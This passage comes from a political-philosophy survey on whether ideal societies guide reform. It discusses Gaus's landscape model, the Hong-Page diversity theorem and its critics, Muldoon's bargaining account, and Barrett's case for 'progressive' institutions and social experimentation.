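Oba also defends the use of Rawls's ideal as a benchmark in response to an example from Wiens. Two societies secure equal liberties and fair opportunities. One is much more unequal, but it also satisfies Rawls's principle about the worst-off, who are slightly better off there than in the other society. The more unequal society ranks higher by Rawls's ideal, which Wiens finds deeply counterintuitive. Oba replies that Rawls counts the social conditions for self-respect among the goods that the worst-off need, so the comparison already allows for any damage that inequality does to their self-respect. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it depends on how well the worst-off are doing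 and would be just as good if nobody had described an ideal society.

### What ideal societies can still teach

Wiens has since narrowed his case against ideals. Eva Erman and Niklas Möller criticised his claim that ideals are uninformative for practical purposes, and in a 2023 reply Wiens called their criticisms "largely correct". He offered a new argument that ideals are uninformative for certain purposes, but left open whether they are informative for others.

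In *From the Best to the Rest* (2025), Wiens argues that models of ideal societies cannot reliably show us how things should be or where we should go, but that they can clarify concepts such as freedom and equality. In an earlier draft of the book, *The Best and the Rest* (2024), he places the burden of proof on theorists who think such a model gives us a reason to accept one view about what we should do over another. He argues that they cannot show how it does so within the usual methods of political theory.

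The draft opens with Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who held that political authority is legitimate only if it leaves each citizen "as free as before". In the society he imagined, all the citizens meet to vote on general laws. They make up their own minds, without parties, and each votes for what they believe is good for everyone. This model makes it clearer that freedom, for Rousseau, consists in obeying laws that one has prescribed for oneself as a citizen. But a modern country would not necessarily become more legitimate by copying one part of the model. Abolishing political parties while citizens went on voting for their own interests might only make it harder for the less powerful to organise.

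Barrett also thinks we can learn something about justice from an ideal, because any standard for comparing societies has to rank the ideal one highest. Suppose that in a perfectly just society, race would have no influence on how people are treated or how their lives go. That rules out some standards, but very different ones remain. One standard might count every law that mentions race as unjust, since the ideal society would have no such laws. Another might count laws that favour the victims of past discrimination as just until its effects have disappeared. Both standards rank the same society highest, but they support opposite policies now.

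## Do diverse perspectives help a society leave a local optimum?

Two people can agree about the perfect society and still support opposite policies, as the two standards on race showed. Gaus thought differences between people could also help them, because when a society seems to have no nearby improvements left, someone who sees the options differently may notice one that everyone else has missed.

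### How a peak can disappear

Whether an option is a local optimum depends on which options someone counts as close to it. Describing the options differently doesn't change their heights but gives them new neighbours, so a peak under one description may not be a peak under another. In the eight-society example, the society with no reforms is a local optimum, but someone who thinks of A, B and C as one package sees the ideal as a neighbour of that society.

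Gaus illustrates this with his democratic socialist, who lives in BMMM and whose ideal is DMDD. He compares her ordering of five societies with another ordering.

| Perspective | Order of similarity |
|---|---|
| The socialist's | BMBM – BMMM – DMMM – DMBM – DMDD |
| The alternative | DMMM – BMMM – BMBM – DMBM – DMDD |

In her ordering, letting officials set incomes (BMBM) raises justice from 50 to 60 but leads away from the ideal. In the alternative ordering, the same change leads toward the ideal, so she would not face The Choice.

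The alternative ordering could also help her later. In her ordering, BMBM is at the end of the line and its only neighbour scores 50, so it is a local optimum. In the alternative, BMBM is next to DMBM, which adds a vote on public goods. Gaus leaves DMBM's score uncertain, but if it were 70, someone with the other perspective could tell her about a gain she would have missed.

Gaus's Fundamental Diversity Insight is that people with a single perspective on justice tend to get stuck at poor local optima, and that people with other perspectives can help them by reinterpreting the problem or making different predictions.

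A new description changes which options people consider, but not what they can do. A society that can adopt only one reform at a time must still become less just on its way to the ideal, even after someone has pointed out the package of reforms. Placing DMBM next to BMBM also doesn't make it easier to predict how DMBM would work, unless the other perspective comes with better knowledge of institutions.

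Neufeld and Watson describe a real case, though it concerns a theory rather than a society. When Rawls asked what principles people would choose without knowing their own circumstances, he did not list sex among the things they didn't know, and he treated them as heads of households. After feminist philosophers objected, he added sex to the list and stopped treating the people as heads of households. The critics could help because they understood his method well enough to show him what he had missed by his own standards.

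### The Hong-Page theorem

Gaus took the idea from a model by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page, who also invented the example of markets, bureaucracies and votes that Gaus adapted. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe each solver by a *perspective*, a way of representing the possible solutions, and a *heuristic*, a way of searching among them. Together these determine where the solver gets stuck. If each member of a group takes over where the last one stopped, the group can get stuck only at an option that is a local optimum for every member. Adding a member can therefore remove sticking points but never create one.

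Their theorem compares a random group with a group of the best individuals. The solvers are looking for the best of a finite number of options, and a search never leaves a solver worse off than where it began. The theorem also assumes:

- **Difficulty.** No solver finds the best option from every starting point.
- **Diversity.** For every option except the best, at least one kind of solver in the population would move on from it.
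- **Uniqueness.** One kind of solver has a higher average score than any other.

Suppose we draw solvers at random from this population and can draw the same kind repeatedly. Hong and Page prove that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N ≥ N₁, such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the N₁ individually best solvers from a random draw of N.

The proof has two parts. Let |X| be the number of options and *m* the chance of drawing the rarest kind of solver. For any option except the best, the chance that nobody in the random group can move on from it is at most (1 − *m*)^N₁. The chance that the group shares any such sticking point is therefore at most

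(|X| − 1)(1 − *m*)^N₁

A large enough random group of solvers will almost certainly find the best option. With 100 options and six equally common kinds of solver, the chance that a group of fifty misses it is at most about 1 per cent.

The second part concerns the group of the best solvers. If N is large enough, the pool contains at least N₁ copies of the single best kind of solver, so the group consists entirely of these copies. They all get stuck in the same places, so together they do no better than one of them alone.

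Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which they placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three different numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11. She checked the points that many places ahead, in order, and moved whenever she found a higher value. There were 1,320 possible solvers when the numbers ran from 1 to 12, and 6,840 when they ran from 1 to 20. The table shows the average values the groups reached over 50 trials.

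| Size of group | Numbers available | Best individuals | Random individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 1 to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 1 to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups won because the best individuals used similar numbers and so got stuck in similar places. But the random groups also gave up very little ability. In one run that Hong and Page report, the best of the 1,320 solvers scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. A hospital that chose its surgeons at random would usually give up more ability than that.

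All the solvers in this simulation had the same perspective and differed only in their heuristics. Gaus is interested in people who order societies differently, so the results apply only indirectly to his argument. However, Hong and Page say they found similar results in another experiment where the perspectives varied.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

Page has called the theorem a mathematical truth, as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that it was false as stated and trivial once corrected.

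Her counterexample uses two options with the same value. One solver moves from the first to the second, and another moves from the second back to the first. These moves satisfy the diversity assumption but improve nothing, and the group never reaches the best option. The problem disappears if no two options can have the same value.

The charge of triviality is more serious. Thompson imagines six kinds of solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce at least one of each kind, and by assumption all six kinds together always succeed. After 10,000 throws, the fifty best solvers will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best kind, which by assumption sometimes fails. The first group's win is therefore unsurprising. Ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would all paint the same wall, but ten people would divide up the work. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics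 in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) similarly objects that the theorem really compares a diverse group with one best agent.

Thompson also showed that the theorem does not explain the simulation. When the solvers can look up to 20 places ahead, none of them can leave the second-highest point on the circle unless the highest lies within the next 20 places. The chance that it does is about 1 per cent, so the diversity assumption almost always fails.

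She then tested whether diversity was what helped the random groups. Groups she chose to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, defend the simulation against this last criticism. Hong and Page's measure compares two solvers' numbers position by position, so it treats (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different even though they contain the same numbers. Grim and colleagues instead chose groups non-randomly, to cover as many different numbers as possible. These groups clearly beat the random ones, so variety in what the members try does seem to be the cause of the better results.

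They also report that Page accepted the need for a rule about ties, which is easy to add, and that Kuehn, in a reply, found that Thompson's other points do little to undermine how political theorists use the result. But we can still learn little from the theorem about a committee of twelve people, because it applies to groups large enough to contain nearly every approach and assumes that between them those approaches can overcome every obstacle. Gaus would need to know whether a society's citizens have such a range of ideas.

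### When experts do better

Grim and colleagues first repeated the simulation with groups of nine. The random group beat the group of best individuals on 97.6 per cent of 1,000 landscapes, with an average score of 94.82 against 92.53. They then looked at why the best individuals did well. All nine top solvers on one landscape used the numbers 4 and 12, but none of the top nine on the next two landscapes used either. The values of neighbouring points were unrelated, so a solver who did well on one landscape had been lucky, and her success did not carry over to another.

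An expert ought to do well on new problems of the same kind. Grim and colleagues therefore smoothed the landscapes by giving random values only to some points and drawing straight lines between them. The top solvers on one smoothed landscape tended to do well on others. Groups of these solvers beat random groups once the randomly set points were more than about four places apart on average. The margin was small. When the average gap was six places, groups of top solvers scored 0.760 and random groups 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1.

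Random groups, which were more diverse, again did better than groups of the best individuals when the solvers had more methods to choose from. With an average gap of eight places, this happened once the available numbers ran up to 24. As a rough rule, random groups did better if the largest available number was at least three times the average gap. They also tended to do better when groups were larger, and worse when groups were smaller.

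Hong and Page's original result thus comes from the kind of landscape where Gaus thinks an ideal is useless. He thinks the landscape of justice is only moderately rugged, so some knowledge should carry over from one society to the next and experts should have an advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how many different approaches there are, and nobody has measured that for political reform.

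Holman, Berger and colleagues, in *Diversity and Democracy*, criticise philosophers who use the simulation to argue that democracies make better decisions than experts would. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. By contrast, Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, thinks critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

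Gaus's Diversity Insight requires only that people with other perspectives sometimes see a better neighbouring social arrangement. This follows from the simpler point that a group gets stuck only where all its members get stuck. It does not require diverse groups to outperform experts.

### When people disagree about justice

That simpler point assumes that everyone wants the same thing and can tell when they have found more of it, as Hong and Page's solvers do. This assumption rarely holds in politics. Gaus's perspectives include standards of justice, so people with different perspectives may give the same society different scores.

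Suppose a socialist and a libertarian take turns, as the solvers do. The socialist moves society from BMMM to BMBM because she thinks officials would distribute incomes more fairly than the market. The libertarian thinks this makes society less just and moves it back. Each considers their own move an improvement, so adding a second member to the group has made them reverse each other's moves forever without removing a sticking point.

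The people who see the world most differently from us may have the most to teach us, but we are also the least likely to understand what they tell us. Gaus calls this the Fundamental Diversity Dilemma. For example, a radical atheist may regard religious belief as a kind of dementia, and a believer may think the atheist is in the grip of evil, so neither will ask the other for advice on reform.

He answers that they can learn from each other indirectly. He borrows the idea of a "republican community" from the philosopher Fred D'Agostino. Its members share enough standards and concerns to use one another's discoveries, though they need not agree about everything. An evangelical Christian may talk to a Roman Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the radical atheist. An idea can then pass between the evangelical and the atheist, even though they dismiss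 each other.

An idea may not get through the whole chain. If each person had an even chance of passing it on, it would get through all three links one time in eight. With five separate chains like this, the chance that it would get through at least one rises to about 49 per cent. Gaus expects a large and varied society to contain many crisscrossing chains, which makes his answer more plausible than the single example suggests. But people may also change an idea as they pass it on, and by the time the atheist finds it acceptable, it may have lost what made it new.

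Gaus's Open Society is meant to let such chains form. He opposes dividing a society into separate communities of like-minded people because, although each community could live by its own view of justice, it would lose contact with anyone who might correct that view. He argues that even people who care only about discovering perfect justice have reason to live among others who are wrong about it.

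### How quickly should discoveries spread?

Information spreads slowly through chains of acquaintances, but that may be an advantage on a rugged landscape. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated a hundred agents searching NK landscapes with 20 parts and K = 5. Each agent copied the best solution among its contacts if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried changing one part. When everyone was closely connected, the group improved quickly but soon converged on a single peak, often a poor one. Agents in sparser networks improved more slowly but ended up higher, because they had time to explore different peaks before a good solution reached them. Fast communication did not have this drawback on a smooth landscape, which had only one peak.

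An experiment with people found the opposite. In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 play an online game, searching a map for oil over 15 rounds. Each player could see the results of three others. The map had a main peak that was hard to find among many lesser ones, which should have favoured slow networks. But groups whose networks spread information quickly did better. Mason and Watts explained this by how the players decided when to copy and when to explore, which Lazer and Friedman had fixed with a simple rule. Fifteen rounds may also be too few for the advantages of slow communication to appear.

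The simulation shows that sharing discoveries faster can make a group do worse, but the experiment shows that it doesn't always. Neither closely resembles political reform, because Lazer and Friedman's agents and the oil prospectors knew exactly how well their contacts had done. Someone who hears about another country's pension reform may not learn for decades whether it worked, and may disagree with others about what counts as success.

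In a 2009 model of scientific research, Muldoon and the philosopher Michael Weisberg studied whether everyone needs to explore. Simulated scientists moved around a landscape with two hills, where each point was a way of studying a topic and its height represented its importance. "Followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided them. Mavericks discovered far more than followers, and adding a few mavericks to a population of followers improved the whole group's results.

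Two critiques followed in 2015. Johanna Thoma noted that the model seems to imply that all scientists should be mavericks, and attributed this to implausible assumptions. In her version, a mixture of explorers and scientists who developed others' discoveries did best, provided they were flexible enough in choosing projects and knew enough about one another's work. J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson found errors underlying the original conclusions, and argued that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. When they extended the model to NK landscapes, they found reason to doubt that learning from others helps much with very complex problems.

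These results only weakly support a policy of encouraging unconventional people. In Thoma's model, the benefit depends on other people understanding the explorers well enough to build on what they find, which Gaus's dilemma makes hard.

### Which experiments can a society try?

Gaus expects some moral change to begin with small groups that adopt a new rule and let others observe it. His example is the university students of the 1960s who rejected the prevailing rules of sexual morality. Their rules spread widely, but the older ones survived in many towns and rural areas. Different groups could occupy different peaks because society did not need to agree on a single answer.

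Gaus acknowledges that the method has limits. The same students could not informally change the rules of property, because people who interact need the same rules about who owns what. For such basic matters, he thinks a society should choose only among rules that nearly everyone finds at least minimally acceptable, even if few consider them the best. Legislation can then move society from one acceptable rule to another. People can also change a vague rule by reinterpreting it. Parents used to accept smacking but not "too much violence", and over time they interpreted that phrase more strictly, until smacking a child in a supermarket became unacceptable.

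This requirement weakens the case that diversity helps a society leave a local optimum. In Hong and Page's model, adding people can only reduce the number of places where a group gets stuck. In an Open Society, new people may propose better rules, but they may also find existing proposals unacceptable, which leaves the group fewer places to go. People could then identify a better neighbouring arrangement but be unable to move to it. The problem is worst for the institutions in Gaus's example, such as public goods and the distribution of income, because a few enthusiasts cannot try out a new tax system on their own.

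Gaus can reply that fewer decisions need to be collective. *How Can We do Political Philosophy?* (D'Agostino, 2018) lists the devices he recommends for this purpose, including markets and "jurisdictional rights", which let people decide certain matters for themselves. Such rights allow one group to change its ways without disturbing everyone else. In the NK model, they lower K, which makes the landscape smoother and easier to explore. But these rights can do little for institutions that have to be the same for everybody.

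### Who is left out?

Neufeld and Watson argue that the Open Society is much closer to Rawls's ideal than Gaus admits. In his later work, Rawls accepted that reasonable citizens would disagree about justice. He required only that their conceptions guarantee certain basic rights, give those rights priority, and ensure that everyone has the means to use them. Neufeld and Watson describe a society whose citizens hold different conceptions of this kind and settle their disagreements democratically. Like the Open Society, it has no single agreed ideal. It also excludes people who refuse to cooperate on terms that others can accept, much as Gaus excludes those who insist on their own ideal whatever anyone else thinks.

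Gaus replies that some exclusion is inevitable wherever people differ deeply enough, and that he does not need Rawls's notion of reasonableness to explain it. The people who cannot join are typically those who value their own integrity above living with others. They may be devout believers or Kantian philosophers, and he declines to call them unreasonable. He adds that nobody is wholly included or excluded, because people may reject one shared rule and accept many others, just as a professor can demand evidence from her students without demanding it from her pastor.

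Gaus's reply partly succeeds. Someone who follows Nozick and denies that the state should guarantee everyone an income falls outside Rawls's family of conceptions, but can belong to the Open Society if he does not insist on getting his way. Gaus can therefore draw on a wider range of perspectives, which matters if the aim is to discover overlooked improvements. But Neufeld and Watson are right that a willingness to compromise plays much the same role in both theories, even if Gaus calls it something else. Partial exclusion is also less reassuring when the rule is a basic one about property or bodily harm, since people who reject it cannot easily go elsewhere.

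D'Agostino, who is otherwise sympathetic to Gaus, worries that too few people may be willing to compromise. He thinks many Americans now regard supporters of the other party as unworthy of moral concern. Gaus answers that politics largely causes this attitude, and that the same people still share countless everyday rules. He gives the example of his own neighbourhood, which had an active residents' association and about as many pickup trucks as hybrid cars. But neighbours can run an association together without discussing justice, and Gaus's chains require people who discuss it.

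A society may most need to hear from the people least willing to compromise. Some American abolitionists refused any settlement that left slavery in place, and Gaus says this attitude makes people unable to share the Open Society's rules. He can answer that others could still learn from them, because sharing rules with people is different from listening to them. That is true, but then a society's openness to ideas depends on more than the terms its members agree to live by.

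## How can reform aim at the long run if the ideal keeps changing?

A society that listens to new ideas may change its mind about what perfect justice requires, as Rawls changed parts of his theory after feminist philosophers criticised it. Reformers who aim at an ideal might therefore give up a sure improvement to move toward a distant society and find, decades later, that they no longer want to reach it. Philosophers call this the moving target objection.

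### Two ways for an ideal to move

In one form of the objection, the ideal stays the same but our view of it changes as we learn. We may learn about justice, as when people who think careers should depend on talent and effort rather than family background later decide that talent is also a matter of luck. Or we may learn about how institutions work, such as that worker-owned firms invest less than we expected. In his essay in the Cosmos + Taxis symposium, Scott Page attributes this form of the objection to Gaus. As a society approaches what it thought it wanted, it learns about itself and the world, and revises its ideal.

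In the other form, the best institutions change because conditions do, even if nobody changes their mind about justice. A pension system that pays retired people out of current workers' taxes may be fair when there are five workers for every pensioner and unfair when there are two. The economic historian Douglass North observed that institutions can be the best available when a society adopts them and far from the best later.

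Better knowledge would help with the first problem, since reformers who scored every society correctly would have nothing to revise. They would still face the second problem unless they could also predict future technology, population and climate. The second problem mainly affects ideals used as targets. A follower of Rawls, for example, can keep the same principles as a benchmark while changing her view of which institutions satisfy them.

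The philosopher Karl Popper raised this objection in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) against planners who first settle society's ultimate aim and then work toward it. If the aim changes along the way, the steps already taken may lead away from the new one, and a society that changes course runs the same risk again. Popper considered such planning futile. He recommended that reformers tackle the most urgent evils with limited measures they could correct.

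On some landscapes, pursuing a changing ideal is not futile. Suppose the reformers' ideal has ten features, and each decade they have a 10 per cent chance of dropping any given feature. After fifty years, they will still want about six of the ten on average, although the chance that they will still want all ten is only about half a per cent. If each feature does some good by itself, most of their work will have been worthwhile. In the eight-society example, however, the reforms work only as a package, and a society that adopts two of the three is worse off than one that adopts none. A changing ideal therefore does most harm where institutions depend heavily on one another. In Gaus's model, that dependence is also why reformers need an ideal.

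### Muldoon's bargains and experiments

Muldoon built a political theory around the expectation that ideals will change. In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, a review of Muldoon's 2016 book of the same title, Frazer quotes Muldoon's view that even the best social contract for present conditions "may become less optimal as social conditions change". Muldoon proposes thinking of "justice as a trajectory", a series of temporary bargains that people expect to renegotiate.

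Muldoon starts from the fact that people classify the world differently as well as valuing different things. In a supermarket, a vegan notices which foods contain animal products, an observant Jew which are kosher, and a dieter which are low in calories. Muldoon first has citizens look for moral beliefs that people support from many perspectives, a procedure he calls the "View from Everywhere". Whatever they agree on limits the bargains they may strike. If they agree on little, they bargain anyway, because they still have to live together.

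In Muldoon's account, groups bargain over rights as well as public money. What a group gives up for a right depends on what other people lose when someone exercises it. Scott's *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, which introduces a symposium on Muldoon's book, gives the example of Lakota people who perform rituals at Devil's Tower in Wyoming. They may care far more about having the site to themselves at certain times than about the right to preach in public. They might give up some other public benefit if climbers agreed to stay away during the rituals. A uniform list of rights does not allow this exchange. Muldoon adds that everyone must end up better off by their own standards than they would without the bargain, and that each group's share must reflect what it contributes.

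Groups can also propose social experiments, and the state would fund small trials of those with enough support. Others can adopt what was tried if they like the results. Muldoon takes this idea from John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living", but applies it to the terms of political cooperation as well as to private life.

In his contribution to the same symposium, which appeared after his death in 2020, Gaus called himself a "fellow-traveler" of Muldoon's. Both thought that a diverse society has to discover its terms of cooperation, because no philosopher can design them. But Gaus doubted that experiments could come first. Scientists can learn from one another's experiments because they largely agree on what counts as a success, whereas citizens may judge the same society very differently.

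Muldoon replied that people can exchange results even if they score them differently. Suppose a region pays every adult a basic income for five years and reports what happened to poverty, working hours and taxes. A socialist may give most weight to poverty and a libertarian to taxes, but both can use the report. This is a good answer to the worry about learning, but it does not settle what to do next. The socialist and the libertarian who kept reversing each other's reforms could agree about every result and still keep reversing them. In Muldoon's theory, they would have to make a bargain to stop.

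The bargain might not be fair, however. In the symposium that Scott introduced, Cynthia Stark recalls an example that Rawls took from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke the piano, and each can hear the other. Matthew would rather both play at once than neither play, while Luke would prefer silence. Because Matthew minds the noise less, he has less to lose if they fail to agree, so Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thought something had gone wrong if a person's tastes could get him a larger share.

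Muldoon answers that real bargains involve many people and many issues. Matthew needs his neighbours' cooperation on other issues, so he will have to compensate Luke or lose it. This argument works if Matthew depends on the others about as much as they depend on him. A rich group that can pay for its own schools, doctors and security depends less on its neighbours. Arnold Farr adds that Muldoon's procedure does not distinguish a group's demand for an advantage from its demand for redress after past oppression.

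Frazer worries more about experiments that fail. Mill left risky experiments to individuals who knew the dangers, whereas a political experiment affects people who never agreed to it. If it goes badly enough, the correction may come too late for its victims, so Frazer wants basic individual rights to be exempt from bargaining. Muldoon thinks that liberal rights themselves began as solutions to conflicts, and that an uneasy compromise today may later become a moral constraint. This explains how a society can acquire new rights, but it offers little protection to people who need a right before others have agreed to it.

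In reply to Gaus, Muldoon says he has given up describing an ideal end point. He thinks past social contract theorists presented their theories as complete when they were answering the problems of their own time, and he expects the same to be true of his. He hopes the procedure for revising the contract can stay the same while the contract's content changes. But people can disagree about the procedure too. Gaus points out that some Christians believe there is only one way to the truth, and so would not trust a moral belief more because people reach it from many directions. Muldoon largely accepts this, and answers that such Christians can still use the procedure to look for rules that everyone can live with.

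### Two kinds of complexity

Barrett (2020) argues in *Social Reform in a Complex World* that fixing one problem at a time is unreliable because institutions interact. If so, Popper's advice to deal with urgent problems may be no more reliable than pursuing distant ideals that keep changing.

*Combinatorial complexity* is the dependence between institutions that Gaus's model describes. Because of it, two reforms may each make a society more just on their own but less just together. *Transitional complexity* means that one change affects which changes can follow. Two reforms may work well together, but adopting one first may make the other harder or even impossible to adopt.

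Barrett illustrates combinatorial and transitional complexity with welfare and immigration. A country might become more just if it made its welfare programmes more generous, or if it opened its borders. The complexity would be combinatorial if doing both brought in so many people that the programmes collapsed. It would be transitional if the two policies worked well together but opening the borders first reduced public support for welfare, as some evidence suggests it might. The following invented scores show how the two cases differ.

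| Policies in place | Score if the two clash | Score if the two work together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Generous welfare only | 60 | 60 |
| Open borders only | 65 | 65 |
| Both | 40 | 80 |

In the middle column, one team of reformers studies poverty and recommends generous welfare, which would raise the score by 10. Another studies the treatment of migrants and recommends open borders, which would raise it by 15. A government that adopts both proposals at once will get a score of 40, not the 75 it may expect.

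Transitional complexity can trap reformers even on a smooth landscape. In the last column, every reform is an improvement and there is only one peak, so Sen's comparisons should be enough to reach it as long as neither reform blocks the other. But suppose voters turn against welfare once the borders are open. A government that opens the borders first because that is the larger gain will then stop at 65. If it starts with welfare, it can reach 80, provided that generous welfare does not turn voters against immigration.

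Barrett notes that Gaus's model assumes that a society always gets nearer to another by becoming more like it. But a reform that copies part of the ideal may create an interest group powerful enough to block the rest. It may also provoke a backlash, as Prohibition and the Fugitive Slave Act did in the United States.

Both kinds of complexity seem to favour ideal theory, since they show why reformers should consider institutions together and look further ahead. But they also make ideals harder to use, because every interaction makes it harder to predict which societies reformers can reach and which steps lead there. Looking only moderately far ahead does not solve the problem, because a medium-sized reform can still get in the way of a larger one.

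### Making a society better at improving

Barrett proposes that reformers pursue long-term justice without aiming at a particular ideal society. He calls a society's institutions *progressive* if they make further improvements more likely and quicker, whatever those improvements turn out to be. He would weigh justice now against gains in progressiveness, whereas an ideal theorist would weigh it against progress toward the ideal.

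People can judge a reform better after trying it than before, and the proposal relies on this. Some other critics of ideals, including Wiens and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, already recommend treating reforms as experiments. Barrett thinks reformers who take this seriously should sometimes choose a less promising reform because they would learn more from it.

A calculation shows when that could make sense. Suppose one reform is certain to bring a society to a score of 60. An untried reform has a 30 per cent chance of bringing it to 75 and a 70 per cent chance of leaving it at 45, so its expected score is only 54. If the society tries the second reform for ten years, it can then keep it if it has worked and switch to the first if it has not. Its expected score after the trial is

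0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 60 = 64.5

Over fifty years, including the ten-year trial, the average is 62.4, which is better than a sure 60. The trial remains worthwhile as long as people can tell whether the reform has worked, and reverse it if it hasn't, within about 21 years. They do not need to know whether 75 is the best score any society could reach.

The quality of the experiment matters too. If a government changes many things at once, nobody may be able to tell which change caused the result. A policy that works in one village may also fail in a whole country. Barrett suggests that modest changes on a large scale may avoid both problems. A society also learns more if it monitors its reforms, keeps good records, and studies what other societies have tried. But politicians often exaggerate a reform's benefits to get it passed, and then have reason to prevent anyone from measuring the results.

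A society gains little from learning if it cannot act on what it learns, so Barrett also values flexibility. In his 2026 survey, he mentions laws that expire unless the legislature renews them, and political systems in which fewer people can veto a change. Unamendable constitutional clauses reduce flexibility.

Too much flexibility would be a mistake, however, since a society that has abolished slavery should not be able to bring it back easily. Barrett therefore wants "selection mechanisms", which keep reforms that work and remove those that do not. Under "experimental democracy", citizens and their representatives vote for a reform, monitor it, and vote again on whether to keep it. Under "polycentricity", different regions or groups try different rules at the same time and copy what succeeds elsewhere. Barrett thinks that the two approaches differ mainly in emphasis and that a society can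 combine them.

A society organised in this way might be certain to fall short of the ideal, because some of its regions would try out unjust rules. In his survey, Barrett compares this to a pandemic in which one of several new drugs will work and the others may be dangerous. Doctors who run trials give up the best possible outcome, in which everyone gets the right drug immediately. But they would be reckless to give everyone the drug they thought most likely to work.

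Barrett rules out experiments that impose severe risks on people who have not accepted them, or whose burdens fall systematically on groups that are already disadvantaged. This partly answers Frazer's objection to Muldoon. But a new national law binds its opponents as well as its supporters, so Barrett's rule can limit the risks to unwilling people but does not make their participation voluntary.

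Barrett and Buchanan (2023), in *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World*, defend experiments as a way to find out both how to achieve social goals and which goals are worth pursuing. They also acknowledge that the results may not be relevant, that nobody may carry out the most informative experiments, and that people may fail to use what they learn. They warn that knowledge and flexibility can serve bad ends. A ruling party might study which voting rules keep its opponents from voting, and a constitution that is easy to amend would then help it adopt those rules. Whether flexibility makes a society more progressive therefore depends on who is likely to use it, which reformers also have to predict.

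### Can a provisional ideal still guide reform?

Defenders of ideals, among them Pablo Gilabert, Amy Berg and Jeffrey Carroll, think the critics demand too much of an ideal. Berg argues that an ideal can be incomplete, describing only some features of a perfectly just society. Gilabert and Carroll stress that it can also be provisional, a best guess that people revise as they learn and as conditions change. Carroll, replying to Barrett, says theorists should be open about the possible need to revise the ideal.

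People often pursue long-term goals in their own lives this way. A medical student who wants to serve the poor may change her mind about what kind of doctor to become, but most of her training will still be useful.

Barrett responds in his survey that incomplete ideals are harder to produce than they seem. Nobody needs a theory of the ideal to know that it would not include slavery, but less obvious features depend on the rest of the society. For example, the best society that people could actually reach might need affirmative action if some inequalities prove impossible to remove, even though an ideal society might seem to have no inequality to compensate for.

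He thinks that admitting a provisional ideal will change gives reformers no reason to make sacrifices for it. He concludes that steps toward the current ideal should count for a little, mostly when other considerations are nearly tied. He does not rule out pursuing a goal that a society may later revise.

How much weight reformers should give the long run depends on what the possible ideals have in common. Suppose they think the ideal is either a market society with a guaranteed income, a welfare state funded by a land tax, or a form of socialism. They are considering building a complete public register of who owns land and wealth. The register would cost money and do little for justice in the short run, but all three societies would need it. The reformers can reasonably build it without knowing which of the three is best, and their work would still be useful if they switched from one ideal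 to another.

Barrett could also support the register, because it keeps options open. The two sides would be more likely to disagree about a costly step that helped with only one of the three ideals, such as transferring all large firms to public ownership. His objection is much stronger there, because reformers may abandon that ideal before they reach it and find the transfer hard to reverse. Provisional ideals are thus most useful for finding steps that many possible futures have in common, which reformers can do without treating any one ideal as the target.

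### Better at improving by what standard?

A critic could object that if nobody can identify the most just society, as Barrett argues, then it seems that nobody can identify the society that is best at improving either. Barrett replies that reformers do not need to identify it. They can look for particular obstacles to improvement, such as rules that give the rich too much influence over which policies survive, and remove them. They would be comparing nearby arrangements, as Sen recommends for justice.

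But fixing obstacles to progress one at a time has the same weakness as fixing injustices one at a time. Suppose a legislature makes every new law expire after three years and also has an independent body study each law's effects for ten years. Each rule might help on its own, but together they would force the legislature to decide whether to renew each law long before its study was finished. Progressiveness can therefore have local optima too, much as Wiens suggested when he described Gaus's Open Society as a peak in a landscape of strategies for moral progress.

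Barrett accepts that there is no guarantee. He claims only that his approach is better than pursuing short-term justice alone or an ideal, and that gains in progressiveness usually make later gains easier. The second claim is plausible for learning, since knowing how institutions work helps with most reforms. It is less clear for flexibility, given the warning that flexibility can serve bad ends. Barrett also defines progressiveness by how a society will develop far into the future, which people are bad at predicting. In his favour, reformers can observe how well existing societies notice and correct their mistakes, whereas nobody can observe an ideal society.

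Reformers must still be able to tell improvements from other changes. For that they need a standard of justice, which Barrett leaves his readers to supply. If his argument about benchmarks is right, the standard need not include a description of an ideal society.

A greater difficulty is that people have different standards. A socialist may see abolishing inheritance tax as a step backwards and a libertarian may see it as progress, so they will disagree about whether a society that keeps cutting such taxes is good at improving. Selection mechanisms do not resolve this disagreement, and may favour reforms for reasons that have little to do with justice. For example, regions that compete for residents may keep taxes low to attract the rich. Muldoon proposes that people with different standards bargain. Barrett leaves open whether a progressive society needs some agreement about justice or whether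 disagreement can itself drive progress.

Everyone's present standard could also be mistaken. Better learning and selection would then help a society pursue the wrong goals more efficiently, unless experience changed people's minds about the goals. Barrett and Buchanan think experiments can change people's minds in this way. For instance, people who once opposed votes for women might have come to see their opposition as unjust after living in a society where women voted. But we have to rely on our own moral views to call this change an improvement.

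## Can moral reflection settle on a local optimum?

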